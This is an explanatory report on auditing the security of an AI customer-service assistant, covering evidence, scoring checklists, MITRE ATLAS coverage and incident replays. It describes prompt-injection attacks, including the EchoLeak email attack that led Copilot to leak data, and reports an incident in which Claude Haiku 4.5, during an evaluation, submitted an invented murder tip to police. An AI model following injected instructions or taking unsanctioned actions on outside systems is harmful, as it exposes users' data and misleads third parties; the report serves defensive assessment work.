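Only the second step has the auditor examine the filter itself, and none of the six specifies how many test messages to use or what miss rate is acceptable, so two auditors could follow them all and reach different conclusions about the same filter. The shop can use the steps to plan what evidence to collect, but it has to add its own thresholds.

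For secure development, the Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to request completed threat models, approvals for AI-related releases and logs of adversarial tests. Unlike a policy, these samples show that people have carried out the process at least once.

TS 104 216 is ETSI's specification for assessing conformity with EN 304 223. In January 2026, techUK described it as still in development, and its current status is unclear. The *TC SAI* page, for the ETSI committee responsible, does not list it but shows only a selection of documents. An assessor should look for the number in ETSI's online catalogue. If ETSI has not published the specification, an assessor can report results against the provisions in EN 304 223 but should not present them as an assessment under TS 104 216.

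Gomez and colleagues organise evidence by lifecycle phase. Their table has 13 kinds of evidence, each with an example of how an auditor could test the control behind it. The last column here adapts one test from each phase to the shop:

| Phase | Kinds of evidence | A test for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Safety framework, board minutes, limits on acceptable risk | Find a release that the gate stopped or changed |
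| Data governance | Records of data origins, privacy assessments, filtering logs | Trace a reply that revealed an address back to its source |
| Model development | Model weights, change logs, bias tests | Compare the hash of the tested model with that of the model in use |
| Evaluation before deployment | Red-team reports, tests for dangerous capabilities | Repeat a corrected attack in different words |
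| Monitoring after deployment | System logs, incident reports | Check that the last incident led to the changes in its report |

Checking whether a release gate has ever delayed a release is particularly useful. If it never has, the organisation may have excellent engineers, or its managers may approve everything. The assessor can read the results behind several approvals to judge which is more likely. After a fix, repeating the attack in different words shows whether the engineers fixed the weakness or only blocked the original wording.

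Some of this evidence, such as tests for weapons-related capabilities, mainly concerns the model's developer. The table also has no phase for the end of a system's life, so the shop needs ETSI's provisions for that. Gomez and colleagues weigh possible arrangements using auditing standards and examples from other industries, but they do not report a trial of the table.

### An early test of third-party assurance

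*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* presents an assessment prototype that has had some practical testing. It covers the quality and effects of AI systems in general, not just security. The assessor identifies the people in each role, interviews them about each stage of the lifecycle and collects material such as data, code and test results. A matrix describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The assessor rates the process and its outcome separately, so a carefully planned monitoring system that does not work cannot earn a high rating for both.

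The research team tried the method on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents that a private firm had already withdrawn, and the team interviewed four of the firm's employees. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing, and the team interviewed seven people there. Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance then gave their opinions in separate interviews.

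The trials uncovered problems. The document tool was built partly because of pressure from managers to do something with AI, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The housing tool's intended users wanted information about its effects but could not get it. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what people knew, and one user struggled to remember earlier stages. Assessors should therefore also collect evidence from interviews, and do so early.

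Most of the experts found the method comprehensive and expected it to be usable. But three thought errors could arise, for example because assessors might judge the same system differently, and one could not imagine any former employer agreeing to an outside assessment. The experts formed these opinions after a short presentation, without trying the method.

The team used lessons from the first system to write the matrix and revise the interview questions, so only the second trial tested a largely finished method. More importantly, the team did not collect the data, performance results or documentation from either system. The trials therefore show that structured interviews can reveal problems in how people develop AI, but they provide little evidence about the half of the method that rates outcomes. Neither trial compared the method with another.

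### When the supplier gives no access

The shop's supplier may refuse to let anyone inspect the original weights or training data. This does not prevent an assessment, but it limits what the assessor can conclude:

| Claim | What the assessor can do | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The refund service enforces its limit | Test the service and read its code | True or false |
| The assistant revealed no personal details in 299 hostile test conversations | Test it through the ordinary interface | True or false, with an upper limit on the failure rate |
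| An independent auditor has checked how the supplier protects its weights | Read the audit report and check its date and scope | True or false, but the quality of the protection depends on the auditor's work |
| The supplier's training data contains no planted examples | Ask about the supplier's checks | Not determined |

The last claim stays undetermined because testing can miss a backdoor. Access to the weights might not settle it either, since the weights contain no readable record of the training data.

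Audit reports can also be falsely reassuring. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to check whether a security certificate or report covered risks specific to AI. An accurate report on the supplier's office network might have no bearing on the model. The Alliance also advises customers not to rely only on the provider's audits, and assessors to ask how the organisation responds when a provider updates or retrains a model.

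Access does not have to be all or nothing. Gomez and colleagues describe several arrangements between AI developers and outside evaluators:

- Apollo Research examined the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, for a limited period and at a limited rate.
- METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage mainly through written answers to a detailed list of assumptions, and rated how strong the evidence was for them.
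- METR also reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether people could fine-tune its gpt-oss-120b model to be dangerous. It worked from documents and did not need the weights, but its conclusions concerned the method and not the model.

A small customer probably has too little bargaining power to get the first arrangement. A written list of questions is more realistic, especially before the shop signs the contract.

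Auditors with restricted evidence can give "limited assurance". This conclusion rests on narrower checks and is weaker than "reasonable assurance", which requires enough suitable evidence to support a firm statement. Gomez and colleagues advise auditors who cannot get technical access to give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

The assessor also has to keep undetermined items in the score. Suppose that on a 20-item supplier checklist, 12 items are true, 2 are false and 6 are undetermined. Leaving out the six gives a pass rate of 86% (12 of 14), so the supplier scores higher by refusing to answer. Keeping them gives 60% (12 of 20). SP 800-53A uses the finding "other than satisfied" both for a problem and for a lack of sufficient information. The prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* is stricter, giving the lowest overall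 rating if access to any part is inadequate. For the shop, it would be clearest to report the numbers of true, false and undetermined items separately.

An undetermined item may also require another control. If the shop cannot find out whether the supplier's model has a backdoor, it can limit what a compromised model could do, keep customers' records away from it and have a second supplier ready.

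### A scored example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before releasing a new version of its assistant, the shop checks 40 items about parts that it controls itself:

| Function | Passed | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Identify | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Protect | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| Detect | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| Respond | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Recover | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| All functions | 34 | 40 | 85% |

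The shop passed all 28 items under the first three functions but only 6 of the 12 under the others, so it is well prepared to prevent an attack but not to handle one that succeeds. A manager who sees only the overall score of 85% would miss this and might reasonably approve the release.

The six failures show what this would mean in practice:

| Failed item | Function | What the assessor found | Risk |
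|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer on duty receives an alert when the assistant issues more than 30 refunds in an hour | Detect | No alert arrived after 31 test refunds | High |
| Staff opened every alert within one working day last month | Detect | Nine alerts stayed unopened for a week | High |
| The monitoring system sends the assistant the same 100 test messages every night | Detect | The nightly run had stopped three weeks earlier | Medium |
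| The engineer on duty receives an alert when the assistant gives the wrong decision on more than three of them | Detect | No alert was possible without the nightly run | Medium |
| Staff can withdraw a given version of the model from every server within 15 minutes | Respond | The exercise took 50 minutes | High |
| Staff can restore the previous approved model within four hours | Recover | The restoration took seven hours | Medium |

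Without a working alert, a fraudster could take $80 on each of fifty orders in an hour, a total of $4,000, before anyone noticed. Even a working alert might go unopened for a week.

One problem can also cause several failures. Restarting the nightly run might fix two of the four Detect items at once, so the 33% could make Detect look slightly worse than it is.

The total also depends on which items the checklist includes. If the shop added ten easy Govern items and passed them all, its score would rise to 88% (44 of 50) without any improvement in security.

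### Choosing how to report the score

Reporting results by function makes the weakness under Detect immediately visible. It works best with counts alongside the percentages, because one item under Respond or Recover changes that function's rate by 33 percentage points. The manager also needs a rule for deciding from the results whether to release the assistant, and the shop should agree on that rule before anyone sees them.

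The shop could set a minimum for each function. If it required two-thirds of the items in every function to pass, Detect would delay the release. Respond and Recover just meet that minimum, so the slow withdrawal of a faulty model would not delay the release by itself. Somebody could also raise Detect to the minimum by adding six easy items and passing them, for a score of 8 of 12.

A better rule for a gate is to mark some items as essential and require all of them to pass. The shop might mark an item as essential if its failure could lead to losses above the limit its directors have approved. The refund alert and the ability to withdraw a model would probably qualify. Adding easy items would then not help a system pass the gate. Managers might still try to mark fewer items as essential, so someone outside the project should approve the list.

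The prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* bases the overall rating on the worst-rated stage, and one poor subcategory rating is enough to lower a stage's rating. Strengths elsewhere therefore cannot hide a serious weakness, but a minor fault has the same effect as a major one. Fixing five of six weaknesses also leaves the overall rating unchanged, which could discourage the people doing the work.

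Weighting items by risk seems like a compromise. Suppose 10 of the shop's 40 items are high risk and worth 5 points each, 10 are medium risk and worth 3, and 20 are low risk and worth 1, for a maximum of 100 points. The shop loses 15 points for its three high-risk failures and 9 for its three medium-risk ones, so it scores 76%. This is lower than the unweighted 85%, but the average still doesn't show that the alert is broken. Doubling the weight of high-risk items lowers the score only to 74%.

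The weights also depend on judgement. If another assessor rated the three high-risk failures as medium, the score under the original weights would be 81%. The difference between 76% and 81% would reflect the assessor's opinion, not the state of the assistant.

Weights are more useful for deciding what to repair first. The shop could start with the refund alert and the unopened alerts, then speed up the withdrawal of models. It should base the release decision on the essential items, and its report should give the results by function and list every failure. The report can leave out the overall percentage, which adds little.

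### From a finding to the next check

A useful report gives the reader enough detail to act on each failure. In a sample finding by Gomez and colleagues, the company had deleted conversation logs before investigators could use them. The entry includes a risk rating, the effect on future investigations, a recommendation to keep logs of suspicious sessions longer, management's response and an owner. For the shop's broken alert, the report should also include the test time and software version so an engineer can reproduce the problem.

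The finding stays open until somebody checks the repair. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to look for a plan with an owner and evidence of completion, and to confirm that the company verified each fix after deployment. The assessor has to make another 31 test refunds and see whether the alert arrives, rather than accept an engineer's note that it "should work now".

Every result then needs a date or event for the next check. According to Gomez and colleagues, organisations usually audit high-risk areas once a year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. They consider annual checks suitable for governance and stable infrastructure but warn that results about a model go out of date much faster, as attackers find new methods and developers change the model. The shop could use this schedule:

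| Item | Next check |
|---|---|
| The filter blocked all 299 hostile messages in the release test | Every release, or when a new kind of attack appears |
| The refund service rejects requests above the limit | A change to the service, or one year |
| Staff can withdraw a given version of the model within 15 minutes | A change to the servers, or six months |
| A named manager answers for the assistant's security | The manager's departure, or one year |

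More frequent checks are not always better, because they take time from the people who run the system, and Gomez and colleagues warn of "assurance fatigue". Automation can reduce the work by collecting logs and comparing settings continuously, but the checking program can also fail. In the scored example, the nightly test had stopped for three weeks and nobody had noticed. The shop therefore needs an alert for missed runs, which the assessor can test by switching off the run for one night.

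## Checking the checklist for gaps

An AI system can pass every item on its checklist and still be vulnerable to an attack that no item covers. Sorting items by function and stage does not prevent this, because those categories describe the defender's work rather than what attackers do. For example, the online shop could have a dozen Protect items in the deployment column, all about refunds, and the cell would look full even if nothing stopped a competitor from copying the model through the chat window.

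An assessor can look for such gaps by comparing the checklist with a catalogue of known attacks, and then with past incidents.

### Coverage by threat

MITRE's ATLAS lists the methods attackers use against AI systems (techniques) and groups them by the attackers' immediate aims (tactics). It also includes mitigations and case studies. The September 2025 release had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). The training body EC-Council has since given a total of 170, apparently counting both techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now publishes a new release every month (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026), so the assessor should record which release the test used.

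Ee and colleagues note that ATLAS deliberately does not rank techniques by priority, because the right order depends on the organisation. But it labels each technique by the evidence behind it, from "feasible" in research to "realized" in actual attacks, so a small organisation could begin with the realized ones.

For each technique, the assessor looks for items that would prevent it, detect it or contain the damage, and writes "none" where there are none. Here are nine techniques traced to the items suggested so far for the shop's assistant:

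| ATLAS technique | Prevents | Detects | Contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection: Direct | Filter tested with 299 hostile messages | Alert above 30 refunds an hour | Refund limit on each order |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Search limited to approved help pages | Alert above 30 refunds an hour | Removal of a hostile page within 30 minutes |
| Poison Training Data | Review of every ticket | Nightly test messages | Withdrawal of a model version |
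| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | Audit report on the supplier's weights | Nightly test messages | Refund requests handled by hand |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Phone code on the editing form | Nightly test messages | Refunds switched off within ten minutes |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | **None** | Alert above 30 refunds an hour | Refund limit on each order |
| Data from AI Services | Release tests for other customers' details | **None** | Withdrawal of a model version |
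| Denial of AI Service | Limit of 4,000 characters a message | **None** | Refund requests handled by hand |
| Extract AI Model | **None** | **None** | **None** |

Six of the 27 cells are empty, and the last row has nothing at all. The checklist has many items about what the assistant may pay out, but none about how many questions a customer may ask it. Four new items would fill most of the gaps:

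- *The chat service refuses further messages from a customer who has sent 200 in a day.*
- *The engineer on duty receives an alert when customers send more than 5,000 messages in an hour.*
- *The assistant's configuration files contain no passwords or access keys.*
- *The engineer on duty receives an alert when a reply contains an address that is not the customer's own.*

The first two limits help against model extraction and denial of service, although a patient attacker with many accounts could stay below them. The shop has to set these limits based on its normal traffic.

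Full rows also need to be checked for gaps. If somebody altered the standing instructions, staff could switch off refunds, but no item requires them to be able to restore the old instructions, because the restoration items cover only the model.

Some gaps have no established mitigation yet. MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act across a user's systems without constant supervision, and described the mitigations for three attack techniques, including Modify AI Agent Configuration, as "Still Under Investigation". For such techniques, an organisation can record the risk and limit what a successful attacker could reach.

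### From a filled cell to a strong control

A filled cell shows that an item exists, which is a long way from showing that the control would hold. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, propose scoring the controls before judging coverage. Their method has 62 controls, each scored from 0 to 3 on evidence such as configuration files and scan reports. The scores feed into ATLAS mitigations, which are either core (they block the attack directly) or optional (they add another layer). Fixed rules then rate how feasible each technique is for an attacker:

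| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 (easiest) | A core mitigation scores 0 |
| 2 | No core mitigation scores 0, but one scores 1 or an optional one scores 0 |
| 1 | No core mitigation is below 2 and no optional one is 0, but a core one scores 2 or an optional one scores 1 |
| 0 (hardest) | Every core mitigation scores 3 and every optional one at least 2 |

For model extraction, Huang and colleagues suggest access control and a limit on requests as core mitigations, with monitoring as optional. Suppose the shop scores 3 for its customer login but 0 for request limits and monitoring. Extraction then has a feasibility of 3, which a better login cannot lower. A fairly strong limit on messages, scoring 2, would lower the feasibility to 2, and adding basic monitoring, scoring 1, would then lower it to 1.

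Huang and colleagues tried the method on five open-source AI projects. They raised the scores of a selected set of controls to 3 on paper and ran the rules again. In vLLM, a program for running language models, the number of techniques with a feasibility of 0 rose from none to nine. The worst ratings stayed the same because they came from missing controls outside the selected set, so the number of controls improved can be a misleading measure of progress.

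They also used an automated solver to prove that a stronger control can never make an attack look easier. The proof covers the consistency of the rules, but people must still judge which mitigations are core. Files in a code repository also cannot show whether staff open their alerts.

A coverage test can also be too coarse to reveal gaps. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2025) checks its own framework by matching each of its layers to ATLAS tactics. A tactic such as exfiltration (getting data out) covers many techniques, so almost any framework will have something that matches it. The organisation should test individual techniques instead, and have someone who did not write the checklist run the test.

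ATLAS also has gaps. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises it for relying on documented attacks and for thin coverage of systems in which several agents work together. Cisco was promoting a rival framework, but the first criticism follows from ATLAS's purpose, which is to record attacks that people have carried out or demonstrated.

### Replaying an attack: EchoLeak

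The other test is to take a real incident and identify which check items should have caught it. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and documents. Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Aim published the details on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it.

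The attack was a form of indirect prompt injection. An outsider could email an employee instructions for Copilot, which might later follow them and send private information to the outsider, even if the employee never opened the email. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use.

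Suppose the shop's office staff used Copilot at the time. The replay finds a problem before it reaches any control. The shop drew the boundary of its assessment by following one refund and one support ticket, and neither passes through Copilot, so no item applied to it. Applying the support assistant's items to Copilot would have helped only a little:

| Item for the support assistant | Result when applied to Copilot |
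|---|---|
| The search returns only pages that the support team has approved | Impractical, because anybody can send an email |
| The filter blocked all 299 hostile messages in the release test | Copilot had such a filter, and the attack got past it |
| The supplier's contract requires it to report any breach of the shop's data within 48 hours | No known breach, so nothing to report |
| The assistant's account can call only the help-page search and the refund service | The right idea, but the item has to cover where data can go |

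A check for missing patches would not have helped either. SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and told customers they did not need to do anything. Even fully updated customers were therefore exposed until Microsoft fixed it.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the flaw to a chain of defences that failed one after another. Their recommendations include keeping trusted and untrusted text apart, controlling access according to where information came from, and filtering what goes out as well as what comes in. For the shop, the most useful new item would be:

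- *No AI assistant that reads email from outside the company can send data outside it without a person's approval.*

Only Microsoft could have built this into Copilot, but a customer could have asked about it before buying, or limited the files that Copilot could read. The item also remains useful after the repair of EchoLeak. In June 2026, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) described SearchLeak, another flaw in the same product that combined prompt injection with other weaknesses. Copilot would still have passed an item that asked only whether Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak.

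### Replaying an event without an attacker

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Nobody had attacked the model. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, one of which had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing somebody matching the description, although the page contained no description.

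The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the police as calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic published its account on 9 October and switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

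Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But by its own account, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Two separate weaknesses are involved. The list of forbidden actions was incomplete, and it was only a list of instructions, like the shop's original rule against large refunds. These items would have failed before or soon after the event:

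| Function | Check item |
|---|---|
| Protect | The test system blocks every form submission to an outside website that staff have not approved |
| Detect | Staff review every action that a model under test takes on an outside website within one working day |
| Respond | Staff tell the owner of an affected website within two working days of finding the problem |

All three belong in the development column of the grid. ETSI's standard has no Detect or Respond provisions at that stage, and most of the shop's own alerts begin at deployment. An assessor who had followed up on those empty cells might well have asked who was monitoring the tests.

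It is less clear whether a security checklist would have covered the event at all. ATLAS would not have, because the event involved no adversary. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) covers only adversarial threats but notes that accidental ones can have similar consequences and deserve attention. NIST's SP 800-53 covers human error, and ETSI requires systems to withstand failures as well as attacks. None of these documents was written for cases where a model does something to a third party's website that its developer did not ask for. If items were sorted by whether a failure would damage the system's own confidentiality, integrity or availability, this event would go on the separate AI RMF list, which a security team may never read.

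The controls themselves are much the same in either case. Blocking unapproved submissions works whether the model is following an attacker's instruction or its own bad idea. The shop should therefore treat any unapproved action on somebody else's system as a security incident and leave the question of cause for later. It should also add an item for its own tests, which matter more once the assistant can change delivery addresses:

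- *The test copy of the assistant cannot reach any real customer, courier or bank.*

Replaying a past incident against the checklist is prone to hindsight bias, because anyone who knows how the incident happened can write an item that would have caught it. The assessor should use the checklist as it stood before the incident, and prefer new items that would also catch a different incident of the same type. An item such as "The assistant does not send tips to the police" is too specific to do that.

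### A gap analysis of companies' promises

The same kind of comparison works on a set of promises. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and Ee and colleagues placed each security-related promise first under the AI RMF and then in a lifecycle of six phases:

| Commitment | AI RMF functions | Lifecycle phase |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing before release | Govern, Map, Measure | Evaluate, iterate and mitigate |
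| Sharing information about safety | Govern | Several |
| Protecting model weights | None | Several |
| Letting outsiders report vulnerabilities | Measure | Operate and monitor |
| Marking AI-generated content | Govern, Measure, Manage | Evaluate, iterate and mitigate |
| Publishing key facts about models | Govern, Map | Staged deployment |
| Research on risks to society | Govern, Map | Plan scope and design architecture |

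The Manage function appears once, and only for marking content. The companies had promised to test their models but had not promised that the results would affect a release. Govern appears five times, mostly for sharing information, with little on who inside the company is accountable for risk. Sorting the promises by lifecycle phase also showed that most came late in development and that two of the six phases had none of their own.

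The row on model weights shows that the grid itself can be flawed. Protecting weights was a reasonable commitment, but it fit nowhere in the grid because the AI RMF leaves such work to the Cybersecurity Framework.

Ee and colleagues call their measure of coverage crude because it counted a whole category as covered if one subcategory matched. They thought the available resources were too limited for the threat-based test and did not run it. They also did not check whether each promise had more than one independent safeguard behind it.

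Later rules partly fill each gap, at least on paper. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. This ties release to assessment. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, and the accompanying code of practice calls for them to allocate responsibility for risk. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These laws target severe harm, so they probably wouldn't cover a false tip that ended up as spam.

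### Whether checklists reduce harm

Finding and filling gaps is worthwhile only if the finished checklist leads to fewer or smaller incidents. The best evidence on this comes from conventional security and is suggestive at most.

Cyber Essentials is a British certificate for organisations that have five basic kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and protection against malware. Researchers at Lancaster University assessed what these controls would do against 200 known vulnerabilities on small companies' networks, and found that they at least partly mitigated nearly all of them. The study tested coverage and did not count real incidents. The UK government published a figure on outcomes in October 2024, reporting that organisations with the controls in place made 92% fewer insurance claims.

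Organisations choose whether to get the certificate, and careful ones are probably more likely to. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and the chance of a claim each year is 1% for careful organisations and 5% for careless ones. If 90% of certified organisations are careful but only 30% of the others are, the certified group's claim rate will be 1.4% and the other group's 3.8%. Comparing the two rates would wrongly suggest that the certificate prevents 63% of claims.

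Even if every certified organisation were careful and every other one careless, selection alone would produce the 92% figure only if careful organisations were 12.5 times less likely to make a claim. That difference would be extreme, so certification seems likely to have some real effect, but the true figure could be far below 92%.

Insurers can also compare answers to security questionnaires with later claims. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan did this in 2023 with questionnaires from hundreds of North American organisations. Those that applied hardening techniques (removing unnecessary features and fixing settings to a secure standard) were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Organisations that used multi-factor authentication, such as a password with a phone code, for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data were only 1.4 times less likely to have one.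 The same selection problem applies, and organisations filled in the questionnaires themselves.

Both comparisons are about having controls, and neither shows whether a checklist caused an organisation to adopt them or whether sorting the checklist by function or stage made any difference.

No such outcome study appears to exist for AI security checklists. Huang and colleagues state that their framework does not predict incident rates, and ETSI adopted its standard only in December 2025. A study would also have to be large. If 2% of organisations had a serious AI incident each year and a good checklist halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. An insurer that asked about AI controls and recorded AI incidents separately could collect the data within a few years.

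### The objection that checklists reward paperwork

Critics of checklists say the benefits might be small because people do what gets the box ticked. Writing a policy takes less work than building a control, so if either one ticks the box, a busy team will write the policy. Huang and colleagues make a related complaint about assessments based on narrative statements, which assessors can interpret differently.

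The usual reply is to write items about outcomes. In Anthropic's test, "The model has written instructions not to submit anything destructive" was true in July, and an assessor could have confirmed it in a minute, but "The test system blocks unapproved form submissions" would have been false. Marsh McLennan's result on multi-factor authentication also supports this approach, since a yes to "Do you use phone codes?" is of little use if one remote login still works without them.

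This reply is largely right, but testing an outcome takes longer than reading a document, so an organisation with a fixed budget will check fewer things. People can also meet a narrow outcome while missing its purpose, for instance by tuning a filter to the test messages.

Outcome-based items also miss outcomes that nobody thought of. Anthropic's list of forbidden actions did not mention forms, and a checklist written by the same people might well have left them out too. The coverage test and the replays partly address this by drawing on ideas from attackers and incidents at other organisations. The shop could repeat the coverage test twice a year with the current ATLAS release, and replay an incident whenever the news reports one involving a system like its own.
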